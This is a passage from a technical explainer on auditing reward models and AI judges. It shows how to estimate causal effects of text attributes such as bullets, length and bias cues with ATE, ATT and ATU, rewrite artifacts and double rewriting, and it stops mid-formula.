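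The naive difference is larger than all of them. The 50 responses with bullets score $(40 \times 3.0 + 10 \times 0.5)/50 = 2.50$ on average, and the 50 without score $(10 \times 2.0 + 40 \times 1.0)/50 = 1.20$, a difference of 1.30. By the earlier decomposition, this is the ATT plus a baseline gap. The responses with bullets would average $(40 \times 2.0 + 10 \times 1.0)/50 = 1.80$ if their bullets were removed, which is 0.60 more than the average of the others, so $1.30 = 0.70 + 0.60$.

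Subtracting the baseline gap from the naive difference therefore gives the ATT and not the ATE. To get to the ATE, the auditor has to subtract one more term:

$$\text{naive} = \text{ATE} + \text{baseline gap} + (1-\pi)(\text{ATT} - \text{ATU}),$$

which here is $0.25 + 0.60 + 0.45$. The 0.60 arises because bullets are more common in technical responses, which score higher even without them. The 0.45 arises because bullets are more common where they help.

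If the technical and casual responses answer different prompts, the baseline gap also contains the free term $b(x)$, the part of the score that depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 1 point to every casual score would leave the ATE, ATT and ATU unchanged, but would reduce the baseline gap to zero and the naive difference from 1.30 to 0.70.

Which responses count as treated depends only on how the attribute is coded. An auditor could define the attribute as "written in plain prose", so that the 50 responses without bullets have $W = 1$. The ATT of plain prose would be +0.20, the ATU −0.70 and the ATE −0.25. These are the effects of bullets with their signs reversed and the ATT and ATU exchanged. When neither form is the obvious default, as with long and short answers, naming the responses is safer, as in "the effect on answers that were already long".

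### Other populations

The three estimands belong to a larger family. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) gives a single formula for it. Let $V$ stand for the prompt and everything in the response apart from the attribute, and let $\tau(v)$ be the effect of the attribute when $V = v$. Then each choice of a weight function $h$ defines a target population and an estimand,

$$\tau_h = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h(V)\,\tau(V)]}{\mathbb{E}[h(V)]}.$$

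*Targeted Learning for Externally Controlled Trials and Beyond* (2026) lists the usual choices of which responses to average over. These choices depend on $g(v)$, the share of responses with content $v$ that have the attribute. In the bullet-point example, $g$ is 0.8 for technical responses and 0.2 for casual ones.

| Estimand | $h(v)$ | Weight on technical | Weight on casual | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
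| ATE | $1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| ATT | $g(v)$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.70 |
| ATU | $1-g(v)$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.20 |
| Overlap effect (ATO) | $g(v)(1-g(v))$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |

The ATO gives most weight to content that occurs about equally often with and without the attribute. It matches the ATE here only because the split between responses with and without bullets is equally uneven for technical and casual responses. If 45 of the technical responses and 25 of the casual ones had bullets, the ATE would still be +0.25 but the ATO would be about −0.10. The ATO mainly helps researchers who have to compare different texts, because close matches are easiest to find where both versions are common. An auditor who can rewrite any response needs it less.

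Lin and colleagues make the same kind of choice when they pick the distribution $P^*$ for their isolated effect. Using the distribution in the whole collection gives an isolated ATE, while using the distribution among texts that have the attribute gives an isolated ATT. They estimated the ATE for Amazon reviews but the ATT for Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, because the ATT needs less overlap. The ATE requires every kind of content to occur both with and without the attribute, whereas the ATT only requires that no kind of content always has it. They compared the Reddit estimates with the result of a clinical trial, but the trial's participants were not the Reddit posters, so even a perfect estimate for the posters could have differed from the trial's result.

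The weight-loss example fits the advice in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, which says that the choice of estimand will probably involve both substantive reasons and the available data. Rewriting makes the available data much less of a constraint, because the auditor can produce the missing version of each response, however rare that version is. The substantive reasons remain, and an auditor's purpose can settle the choice much as the purpose of a policy study can. According to *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026), the ATT is the most relevant estimand for policy if the treated group is representative of everyone who is ever likely to be treated. A decision about treating everyone calls for the ATE. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) recommends the effect on the untreated for planning to extend a programme to people outside it.

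The auditor first has to choose a target population. Greifer and Stuart (2021), in *Choosing the Causal Estimand for Propensity Score Analysis of Observational Studies*, describe an estimand as a causal effect "with reference to a specific target population". *Selection on treatment in the target population of generalizabillity and transportability analyses* (2022) separates two decisions that are easy to confuse. In its example, patients take either dabigatran or warfarin. Researchers first have to specify which patients they mean, and can then ask about the effect in all of them or only in those who take dabigatran. Likewise, the ATT of length is incomplete until the auditor says which population the long answers come from, such as HelpSteer or the logs of a particular chat assistant.

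The sampling design can also change the ATE by accident. In the bullet-point example, suppose an auditor draws 80 responses with bullets and 20 without, keeping the usual mix of technical and casual responses within each group. The ATT and ATU stay at +0.70 and −0.20, but the ATE becomes $0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times (-0.20) = +0.52$. Many audits balance their samples so that half of the responses have the attribute, which may be far from the share users see. The resulting ATE applies only to a population with that balance. If the auditor also reports the ATT and the ATU, readers can recompute the ATE for a different share, as long as the mix of content within each group stays the same.

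### Gaps in the *RATE* results

Reber and colleagues write that the ATT, ATU and ATE "can differ substantially from each other" and that there is no general reason to expect them to align. The appendix to *RATE* therefore plots all three separately for complexity, helpfulness, length and sentiment.

The same appendix lists randomly chosen texts with their ArmoRM scores. Eight of them are ELI5 answers, four originally short and four originally long, that GPT-4o rewrote to change their length. For each answer, the table gives the effect of length, which is the score of the long rewrite minus the score of the short rewrite.

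| Originally short | Effect of length | Originally long | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person shooters | +0.0073 | Cricket and baseball | −0.0075 |
| Solid-state drives | +0.0103 | Gravity | +0.0054 |
| Aluminium foil | −0.0087 | The website Digg | −0.0034 |
| Industrialisation and communism | +0.0075 | Nuking a hurricane | +0.0054 |
| **Mean (ATU)** | **+0.0041** | **Mean (ATT)** | **0.0000** |

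Since there are four of each, the ATE estimate is the midpoint of the two means, +0.0020. The individual effects range from −0.009 to +0.010, so the 0.004 gap between the means, each taken over four texts, could easily be due to chance. Eight texts are enough to illustrate the calculation but too few to show whether length affects short and long answers differently.

These answers also show how the method of rewriting can produce a gap. Comparing each original with a single rewrite gives an ATU estimate of +0.0291 and an ATT estimate of +0.0085. One likely cause is that GPT-4o tidies whatever it rewrites and ArmoRM seems to give tidier text higher scores, which inflates the apparent effect of length on short originals and reduces it on long ones. Across the whole ELI5 dataset, Reber and colleagues found "drastically different" estimates of all three estimands depending on whether they rewrote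 once or twice, with similar discrepancies for other attributes and datasets. A gap between the ATT and the ATU in an audit that rewrites only once is therefore weak evidence that the attribute's effect on reward differs between the two groups of responses.

### Which estimand should stay constant?

Reber and colleagues built datasets from HelpSteer in which helpfulness was increasingly correlated with complexity, to check that the estimate does not change when the reward model stays the same. This check suits the ATE because half of the responses in every dataset are helpful and half are complex, and the datasets differ only in how often the two attributes occur together.

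Let $\delta_c$ be the effect of helpfulness on complex responses, $\delta_s$ its effect on simple ones, and $q$ the share of helpful responses that are complex. Because both halves are fixed, $q$ is also the share of unhelpful responses that are simple. If the effect of helpfulness depends only on complexity, then

$$\text{ATE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_s, \qquad \text{ATT} = q\,\delta_c + (1-q)\,\delta_s, \qquad \text{ATU} = (1-q)\,\delta_c + q\,\delta_s.$$

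The ATE does not depend on $q$, so strengthening the correlation should not change it, even when $\delta_c$ and $\delta_s$ differ. The ATT and the ATU depend on $q$ and differ by $(2q-1)(\delta_c - \delta_s)$. The table combines four of the eleven datasets with invented effects of +0.6 for complex responses and +0.2 for simple ones.

| $q$ | Helpful and complex | Unhelpful and complex | Helpful and simple | Unhelpful and simple | ATE | ATT | ATU |
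|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,287 | 1,287 | 1,287 | 1,287 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 1,931 | 643 | 643 | 1,931 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 2,318 | 256 | 256 | 2,318 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 2,575 | 0 | 0 | 2,575 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With these effects, a perfect estimator of the ATT would rise from 0.40 to 0.60 across the datasets, and an auditor who expected it to stay flat would wrongly reject it. In this trial, Reber and colleagues plotted the ATE, which should stay flat.

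Holding both halves fixed does not guarantee a constant ATE, however. The effect may also differ between responses that are equally complex. Write $e_{hc}$ for the average effect on helpful complex responses, $e_{us}$ for the effect on unhelpful simple ones, and so on. The ATE is then

$$\text{ATE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[q\,e_{hc} + (1-q)\,e_{uc} + (1-q)\,e_{hs} + q\,e_{us}\big],$$

which is the same for all $q$ only if $e_{hc} + e_{us} = e_{uc} + e_{hs}$. This condition holds if complexity alone determines the effect. It could fail if, say, many unhelpful complex responses contained errors, and making them helpful meant correcting the errors. Put their effect at +1.0 and keep the other invented numbers. The true ATE would then fall from 0.50 in the first dataset to 0.40 in the last, because the last contains no unhelpful complex responses. So a small drift in the ATE estimate would not have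 proved that the estimator was at fault. The stability of the double-rewrite estimate is what one would expect if it were accurate and the condition roughly held.

### Comparing reward models

An average effect depends on both the reward model and the responses it is averaged over. Call the reward model from the bullet-point example A, and let B be another that adds 0.1 to any response with bullets. Over the 100 responses, half technical and half casual, A has an ATE of +0.25 and B has +0.10, so A appears to favor bullets more. If 80% of the responses were casual, A's ATE would be $0.2 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.20$ and B's would still be +0.10, so the order would reverse. An auditor who tested A on programming questions and B on small talk could not tell how much of the difference in results came from the reward models. Averaging over only one kind of response gives a conditional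 effect.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Suppose developers train a chat model against A and then repeat the audit with fresh responses to the same prompts. The chat model has learned to use bullets more often, in all 50 technical responses and 20 of the casual ones. Although the reward model hasn't changed, the ATT falls from +0.70 to $(50 \times 1.0 - 20 \times 0.5)/70 = +0.57$. The ATU also falls, from −0.20 to −0.50, because only casual responses are left without bullets. The ATE stays at +0.25 because the mix of technical and casual responses is the same, but it would change if training also changed the content of the responses.

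The rule that assigns $W$ also affects which responses the ATT averages over. If one audit counts an answer as long above 150 words and another above 300, their ATTs cover different answers. Filters can narrow this set further. In the IMDB trial, Reber and colleagues dropped every review whose original or rewritten text exceeded 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the estimates do not cover the longest reviews or those that became too long when GPT-4o expanded them.

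An auditor comparing several reward models can avoid these problems by using the same set of rewrites for all of them. Generating the rewrites and second rewrites for 25,000 IMDB reviews cost Reber and colleagues about $60, and any number of reward models can then score the same texts. The auditor can subtract one model's effect from another's for each response before averaging, which cancels the variation between responses that both models share. Using the same responses does not correct for differences in the models' score scales.

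If an audit has already used different responses, an auditor who kept the effect for each response can sometimes average the effects again with the weights of another population, as in the table of weight functions. *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, which Lin and colleagues developed for experiments in which people read texts, uses a similar idea. They used comments that crowdworkers had labeled as hate speech or not, taken from Reddit and from Gab, a platform where users sometimes move after other sites block them. They estimated how five features of the Reddit comments affected whether a comment seemed hateful, then gave more weight to the Reddit comments that resembled those on Gab. Internet slang, expressions of insight and mentions of family had no significant effect on Reddit, but after the reweighting each made a comment significantly less likely to seem hateful. Estimates directly from the Gab comments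 agreed with these shifts.

These were natural effects, so some of the difference may come from other features that accompany slang or talk of family on each site. The readers were people, not reward models. Reweighting also requires the original collection to contain texts like those in the new one. Lin and colleagues suggest that technical manuals and Shakespeare's poetry may be too different for an effect measured on one to apply to the other. Similarly, an auditor who has tested bullet points only in technical responses has no casual responses to give more weight, and would have to collect and rewrite some.

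## Why do adding and removing an attribute give different effects?

An auditor who adds bullet points to some responses and removes them from others often measures two different effects. If the rewrites were perfect, the effects could differ only because the starting responses differ, which makes the ATU differ from the ATT.

In real audits, the gap can have three other causes. The same rewrite artifact can inflate the effect in one direction and deflate it in the other. The rewriter may also be better at adding bullets than at removing them. Finally, when an audit compares an ordinary response with one version that has more of some quality and another that has less, the score may change more for one step than for the other. The first two causes come from the rewriter, so an auditor who finds a gap has to rule them out before attributing it to the reward model.

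### One artifact, two signs

Suppose that the rewriter tidies whatever it touches and that the tidying raises the score by $e$, whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute. Let the attribute's true effect be $\tau$ for every response. An auditor who adds the attribute subtracts the original's score from the rewrite's. An auditor who removes it subtracts the rewrite's score from the original's:

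$$\text{adding:}\quad \big[R(x,Y(0)) + \tau + e\big] - R(x,Y(0)) = \tau + e$$

$$\text{removing:}\quad R(x,Y(1)) - \big[R(x,Y(1)) - \tau + e\big] = \tau - e$$

With $\tau = 0.2$ and $e = 0.3$, the estimated effect of the attribute is +0.5 from adding it and −0.1 from removing it. An auditor who adds the attribute would report a clear preference for it, and one who removes it would report a slight dislike, although its true effect is the same for every response. Both rewrites raise the raw score, by 0.5 for adding and 0.1 for removing. When an artifact is larger than the effect, rewrites in opposite directions move the score the same way, as in a study of AI reviewers where making prose more technical and making it less technical both raised scores.

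Averaging the two directions helps only if the groups are the same size. If a share $\pi$ of the responses have the attribute, the single-rewrite estimate of the ATE tends to

$$\pi(\tau - e) + (1-\pi)(\tau + e) = \tau + (1 - 2\pi)\,e.$$

| Share of responses with the attribute | Estimated average effect (true effect 0.2) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.02 |
| 90% | −0.04 |

At 80% the effect is almost zero, and above about 83% it changes sign. A balanced sample gives the right answer here only because the artifact is equally large in both groups. If rewriting improves the responses with the attribute more than the others, the average is wrong even at 50%.

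### Typos that follow vowels

Reber and colleagues built a test in which the artifact affects only one group. Their attribute was whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to a reward model. They scrambled the spelling of some words only in the IMDB reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to switch its first letter between vowel and consonant, and the reward model FsfairX scored all the versions.

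A misspelled review about the pleasure of seeing old film stars again began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" but also corrected every typo without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When asked to make the review start with a vowel again, it returned a clean version beginning "It was great", which also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites, which both have correct spelling, gives zero.

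A review without typos began "My girlfriend". GPT-4o changed this to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend", keeping the change to an ex. The original and the first rewrite both scored −5.2, and the second rewrite scored −5.1, so a single rewrite gives an effect of zero. In this pair of examples, the single-rewrite estimate is about right for adding an initial vowel but wrong by two points for removing one. GPT-4o had the same kind of instruction both times, and the estimates differ in accuracy because only one of the originals had typos to correct.

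When the researchers repeated the test with more and more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the double rewrite handles artifacts that resemble spelling corrections. GPT-4o makes such corrections nearly every time, and it can correct a given typo only once. The result may not extend to changes in tone, which may be less regular and which a rewriter can repeat on every pass.

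### Rewriting twice

Double rewriting never uses the original's score. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ for the rewrite of response $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$. The effect for one response is then

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute,} \\[4pt] R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

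Both texts in each comparison have been through the rewriter. If each carries the same artifact $e$, the difference is $(\tau + e) - e = \tau$ in both directions.

Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average under two assumptions. They divide everything in a response other than the attribute $W$ into the features $Z$ that rewriting never touches, such as the topic, and the features $\xi$ that rewriting may change, such as spelling. They assume that the rewriter replaces $\xi$ with a fresh draw $\tilde\xi$ from a distribution that does not depend on the direction of the rewrite. They also assume that the reward is additive, $R = R_{W,Z}(x,W,Z) + R_\xi(x,\xi)$, so that spelling, for instance, is worth the same with and without the attribute. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

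$$\big[R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) + \mathbb{E}R_\xi(x,\tilde\xi)\big] - \big[R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}R_\xi(x,\tilde\xi)\big],$$

where the two spelling terms cancel and leave the attribute's effect. The researchers present these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and say that the theorem's purpose is to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer at all.

Each condition can fail in a way that an auditor might not notice. The table keeps the true effect at 0.2 and varies only the artifact:

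| Artifact | Adding, one rewrite | Removing, one rewrite | Adding, two rewrites | Removing, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in every rewrite, does not build up | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 when adding, 0.1 when removing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 in every rewrite, builds up | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the artifact depends on the direction. Double rewriting makes the two directions agree, but on 0.4 instead of 0.2, so agreement does not prove that the estimate is right. In the bottom row, each pass through the rewriter adds 0.3, as might happen if every pass made the text a little more polished. The artifact is then 0.6 after the second rewrite, so double rewriting only swaps the two wrong estimates.

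A reward that isn't additive causes a different problem. Suppose that a formal tone adds 0.4 to the score of a well-spelled answer but only 0.1 to a misspelled one. Double rewriting compares two clean texts, so even for answers that were full of typos it gives 0.4, the effect of formality in GPT-4o's prose. That may be enough for an audit of how a reward model scores the output of chat models, which rarely misspell words, but it would not be enough for an audit of how it scores text that people wrote.

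### Two answers, three scores each

Two of the eight ELI5 answers that Reber and colleagues scored with ArmoRM show both steps of the procedure. One, about the controls of first-person shooter games, was originally short, and the other, about the difference between baseball and cricket, was originally long.

| Answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of length, one rewrite | Effect of length, two rewrites |
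|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter games | 0.11672 (short) | 0.15462 (long) | 0.14736 (short) | +0.0379 | +0.0073 |
| Baseball and cricket | 0.14019 (long) | 0.13259 (short) | 0.12511 (long) | +0.0076 | −0.0075 |

The shooter answer went from short to long, and after GPT-4o made it short again, it scored 0.0306 higher than the original. About four fifths of the apparent gain from length therefore remained. The original begins in lower case and mentions "wolfenstein and quake" without capitals, whereas both rewrites are in tidy, complete sentences.

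The cricket answer's score fell at both steps, by 0.0076 when GPT-4o shortened it and by 0.0075 when GPT-4o lengthened it again. The score of the answer about the website Digg also fell twice. A bonus for tidiness can't explain this. Shortening an answer may discard details that the rewriter can't recover, so that the second long version contains padding where the original had facts. Across the eight published answers, rewriting to the other length and back raised the scores of the four short originals by 0.025 on average and lowered those of the four long ones by 0.009. If shortening does lose information in this way, the artifact depends on the direction of the rewrite, whereas the theorem assumes that it doesn't.

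Individual responses are not enough to establish an average effect. The double-rewrite effects of the eight answers have a standard deviation of about 0.008. If that spread is typical, an auditor would need roughly 55 answers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 0.004 gap like the one between the short and long groups.

### Adding and removing as two different jobs

Double rewriting cancels the side effects of a rewrite but does not correct for an incomplete one. Suppose the rewriter adds an attribute fully but removes only 60% of it, and the score responds in proportion. If the true effect is 0.2, adding once gives 0.20 and removing once gives 0.12. Rewriting twice gives 0.12 in both directions, because every comparison includes one removal.

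He and colleagues provide figures on both directions. They train a language model, the explainer, to read two responses that a reward model scored differently and to propose short reasons for the difference, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context". They then test each reason on the reward model. GPT-5-mini adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response, which counts as an ADD success if the score rises at all, and removes it from the higher-scored response, which counts as a REMOVE success if the score falls at all. The evaluation used 300 pairs of responses that the explainer had not seen in training, with three proposed reasons for each pair. These are the success rates for the explainer built on Qwen3-4B:

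| Reward model | ADD | REMOVE | Both | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 27.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 59.4% | 51.7% | 41.4% | 28.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 53.3% | 42.9% | 23.3% |

About a quarter of the reasons passed in one direction and failed in the other, so an audit that tested only one direction would often have reached a different verdict. The researchers built explainers on three language models and tested each on all three reward models. ADD succeeded more often than REMOVE in eight of the nine combinations, by up to nine percentage points.

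Uneven rewriting skill may account for some of this. He and colleagues had two language models grade rewrites of 50 pairs from 1 to 10 for changing the target behaviour and leaving the rest alone:

| Instruction to the rewriter | Grader | ADD | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply add or remove the behaviour | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Simply add or remove the behaviour | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
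| Edit around phrases that show the behaviour | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Edit around phrases that show the behaviour | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

With a simple instruction, removal was graded one to one and a half points worse than addition. Inserting a friendly sentence is easier than taking friendliness out of a whole answer. Finding the relevant phrases first, the method used for the success rates, closed most of the gap. However, the grades don't measure the direction of any remaining errors, and GPT-5-mini graded its own rewrites.

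The two instructions also differ. Under the ADD prompt, the rewriter must make a minimal change and add no new facts. The REMOVE prompt puts successful removal first and allows edits beyond the marked phrases until the behaviour is gone. In one published example, this led to very different edits of two replies to the question "Why can cattle fly?" The lower-scored reply was muddled and at one point implied that cattle have wings. To make it answer directly, GPT-5-mini added a plain statement at the front that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose by 2.73. The higher-scored reply already opened with that statement. To make it less direct, GPT-5-mini moved the statement to the end of the explanation, and the score fell by 1.31. Clarifying a confused answer and reordering a correct one are not opposite edits, so there is no reason to expect matching effects.

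### Adding to the worse answer, removing from the better one

The design also makes the starting responses differ in a way that the ATT and the ATU do not describe. He and colleagues add a behaviour to a response that lacks it and that scored lower than its rival, and remove it from a response that has it and that scored higher. The two success rates therefore concern

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y^L_{+m}) - R(X, Y^L) \big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y^H) - R(X, Y^H_{-m})\big],$$

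where $Y^L$ and $Y^H$ are the lower- and higher-scored responses and $m$ is the behaviour, though they record only how often each difference is positive. This is a further estimand. It suits the researchers' purpose, which is to explain why one response beat another, but it leaves out responses that lack the behaviour and win anyway.

Choosing responses by score can itself produce a gap between the two effects. Suppose an answer's first good feature adds 3 points, the second 2 and the third 1. Adding a second good feature to a poor answer then raises its score by 2 points, while removing one from a good answer that has three lowers its score by only 1. In another published pair, someone asks whether a MacBook has three legs or four. The lower-scored reply said it has four, and the higher-scored one explained that a laptop has none. Adding a clarification to the wrong reply raised its score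 by 5.56 points, while removing the clarification from the right one lowered its score by 0.33.

The reverse also happens. For a question about mixing red and blue paint, making the chattier answer more concise raised its score by 0.27 points, while making the concise answer chattier lowered its score by 3.28 points.

A behaviour with no effect could sometimes pass the test. A careless edit to a good answer is likely to make it worse, and an edit to a poor answer has a fair chance of improving it, so both results can match the predictions by chance. The natural baseline is the success rate of random edits to the same responses. Without it, 65% is hard to interpret, although the explainer can still be compared with others given the same test. On FsfairX, GPT-4o's own explanations had an ADD rate of 45.6% and a REMOVE rate of 43.5%.

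### More and less from the same starting point

A reward model that scores one text at a time gives a single score difference between two versions of a response, so adding an attribute and removing it have effects of equal size and opposite sign. The sizes can differ when there are three versions: an ordinary one, one with more of some quality and one with less. Reber and colleagues remark that human preferences are often asymmetric and that one might expect the same of reward models. They cite Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than equal gains. But a loss is measured from a reference point, and a model that scores each text separately has none.

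In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an audit of this kind on AI judges, language models that rate an answer from 1 to 10. They mainly studied where bias arises inside the models, but they measured it first. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, collected one answer to each from a pool of six language models, and made a positive and a negative version of every answer for each of seven cues. Both versions come from the same answer, so different starting responses cannot explain a gap between them.

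Four of the cues also leave the answer unchanged, so rewriting can't damage it. The researchers added a label naming GPT-4 or GPT-2 as the source (prestige), or a note about how many reviewers liked the answer (bandwagon), whether anyone had revised it (refinement) or who wrote it (diversity). A language model inserted citations or "citation needed" marks for the authority cue, and edited the prose for verbosity and sentiment.

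All seven judges lowered their scores for negative cues much more than they raised them for positive ones. The average penalty ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, and the average gain from 0.02 for GPT-4.1 to 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on all 4,500 questions are less uniform across cues. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Cue | Positive version | Negative version | Positive minus negative | Midpoint of the two changes |
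|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | +0.77 | −0.57 | 1.34 | +0.10 |
| Sentiment | +0.17 | −0.07 | 0.24 | +0.05 |
| Verbosity | +0.16 | −0.60 | 0.76 | −0.22 |
| Authority | +0.02 | −0.79 | 0.81 | −0.39 |
| Prestige | +0.01 | −0.38 | 0.39 | −0.19 |
| Diversity | −0.19 | −0.94 | 0.75 | −0.57 |
| Bandwagon | −0.46 | −1.56 | 1.10 | −1.01 |

The positive average in the comparison of judges covers only the five cues that raised scores. Leaving out bandwagon and diversity, whose positive versions lowered scores, lifts Llama's average gain from 0.07 to 0.23. Selecting cues by their results is a poor way to estimate an average, but here it makes the gain look closer to the average penalty, which is 0.70 over all seven cues, and so understates the asymmetry. Xu and colleagues describe averaging over all seven cues when they explain their statistical tests, so it isn't fully clear which average the other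 judges' figures use.

A ceiling on scores could produce the same pattern, because an answer that already scores 9 can't rise by more than a point. The researchers checked this with a strict prompt, which included the instruction that "only truly exceptional answers deserve a score of 7 or higher". For GPT-4.1 without step-by-step reasoning, this prompt lowered the average score of the original answers from 8.46 to 5.27. The gain from positive cues stayed near zero, at −0.01 with the lenient prompt and +0.02 with the strict one, while the penalty shrank from 0.75 to 0.36. Prompts that asked for reasoning first gave similar results. The check rules out the top of the scale as the explanation, but reserving scores of 7 and above for exceptional answers may create a lower ceiling. However, Llama's average reached 6.61 with the positive refinement note under the same strict prompt, so a cue can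 still raise scores under that prompt.

The bandwagon result suggests another explanation. Telling the judge that 96% of earlier reviewers rated an answer highly lowered its score. Perhaps any such note looks out of place at the end of an answer and lowers the score whatever it claims. If the note's presence changes the score by $c$ and its message moves the score up or down by $d$, the positive version changes the score by $d + c$ and the negative one by $-d + c$. This is the artifact formula, with the note in place of the rewriter's tidying. The midpoint of the two changes is $c$ and half their difference is $d$, which for bandwagon would be −1.01 and 0.55. On this reading, the judge responds equally strongly to good and bad reviews, and the two effects differ in size because adding any note lowers the score.

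Comparing three versions of an answer can't distinguish that reading from a judge that weighs bad news more heavily, because both fit the same three scores. Adding a neutral note, such as one stating only that reviewers had read the answer, would distinguish them. The cues are also not exact opposites. One example of the diversity cue contrasts an "LGBTQ+ advocate" with a "known extremist", and there is no basis for saying that these are equally far from an author who isn't described. Even the effect of the percentages depends on the judge's default assumption. If the judge treats an answer by default as one that most reviewers approve, 96% is slightly better than that default and 19% is much worse.

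Human ratings make it less likely that the judges penalized the altered answers because the edits had damaged them. For six of the cues, all except prestige, three graduate students compared 250 altered answers with their originals on a scale where 3 means equal quality. The average ratings were between 2.94 and 3.04, so the edits had not noticeably damaged the answers, and the judges' penalties are therefore a response to the cues. The judges' results don't show whether reward models, which return a score without following a grading instruction, respond as unevenly.

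### Telling the causes apart

Artifacts are the best thing to check first, because they distort every other check. An auditor can have the rewriter rephrase a response without changing the attribute. In the example with an effect of 0.2, this would raise the score by 0.3, and subtracting that from the raw change in each direction would leave +0.2 for adding and −0.2 for removing. A second test is to change the attribute, change it back, and compare the response's score with the original's. Reber and colleagues did this for sentiment on HH-RLHF, and the distribution of ArmoRM's scores shifted after the two rewrites, although each response had its original sentiment label again. A third rewrite shows whether artifacts build up. It has the same attribute value as the first, so the two should score about the same if artifacts don't build up.

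An auditor can detect uneven rewriting skill by measuring the attribute in the texts. Word counts are enough for length. If the rewriter doubles short answers but trims long ones by only a tenth, the two directions measure different changes, and the auditor can adjust the instruction until they match. For attributes such as warmth, people or a classifier can rate each text without knowing which version it is. Without this check, double rewriting would hide the problem by making both directions equally wrong.

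If the rewrites change only the attribute, and by similar amounts in both directions, any remaining gap may come from differences between the responses that started with the attribute and those that started without it. The auditor can check this by estimating both effects separately within each kind of response, for example technical and casual. If the gap disappears within each kind, it came from the different mix of technical and casual responses in the two groups. A gap that remains may still reflect some other difference between the groups that the auditor did not separate.

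To test for an uneven response, an auditor needs several versions of the same original. A length audit could use versions of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, all of them rewrites, so that no version gains or loses by being untouched. If the score rises by 0.4 from 50 to 100 words, by 0.1 from 100 to 200 and not at all after that, then lengthening 100-word answers and shortening them will change the score by different amounts, even with a perfect rewriter. The auditor can then report the whole curve of score against length.

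## When does the effect depend on the prompt and the rest of the response?

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points to a longer answer when the user asks for a detailed explanation, and subtracts 0.5 points when the user asks for the capital of Peru. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the ATE of length is zero. A reward model that ignores length also has an ATE of zero, but it gives both versions of every answer the same score. The first model scores one version higher on every prompt, which gives that version a win probability of 62%.

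To tell these two reward models apart, an auditor needs the conditional effect, the average effect within one kind of prompt or response. If $G$ labels the groups and $p_g$ is the share of responses in group $g$, then

$$\tau(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid G = g\big], \qquad \text{ATE} = \sum_g p_g\,\tau(g).$$

The groups can describe the prompt, the rest of the response or both. Conditional effects differ when the attribute's effect on the reward depends on the surrounding content, as with the bullet points that added 1.0 to the reward in technical responses and subtracted 0.5 in casual ones. The ATE is a weighted average of the conditional effects, so effects with opposite signs partly cancel.

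### Evidence from reward models

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which only the prompt changes. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, once under the original prompt and once under a copy with a different demographic detail. They kept only the responses that this swap left unchanged. The reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person, and the size of the gap depended on which of the two prompts the response was sampled from.

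The gap alone says little about preferences, because it includes the free term $b(x)$, which preference data does not determine. The dependence on the response is more informative. For prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the quantity

$$\big[R(x_1,y_1) - R(x_2,y_1)\big] - \big[R(x_1,y_2) - R(x_2,y_2)\big]$$

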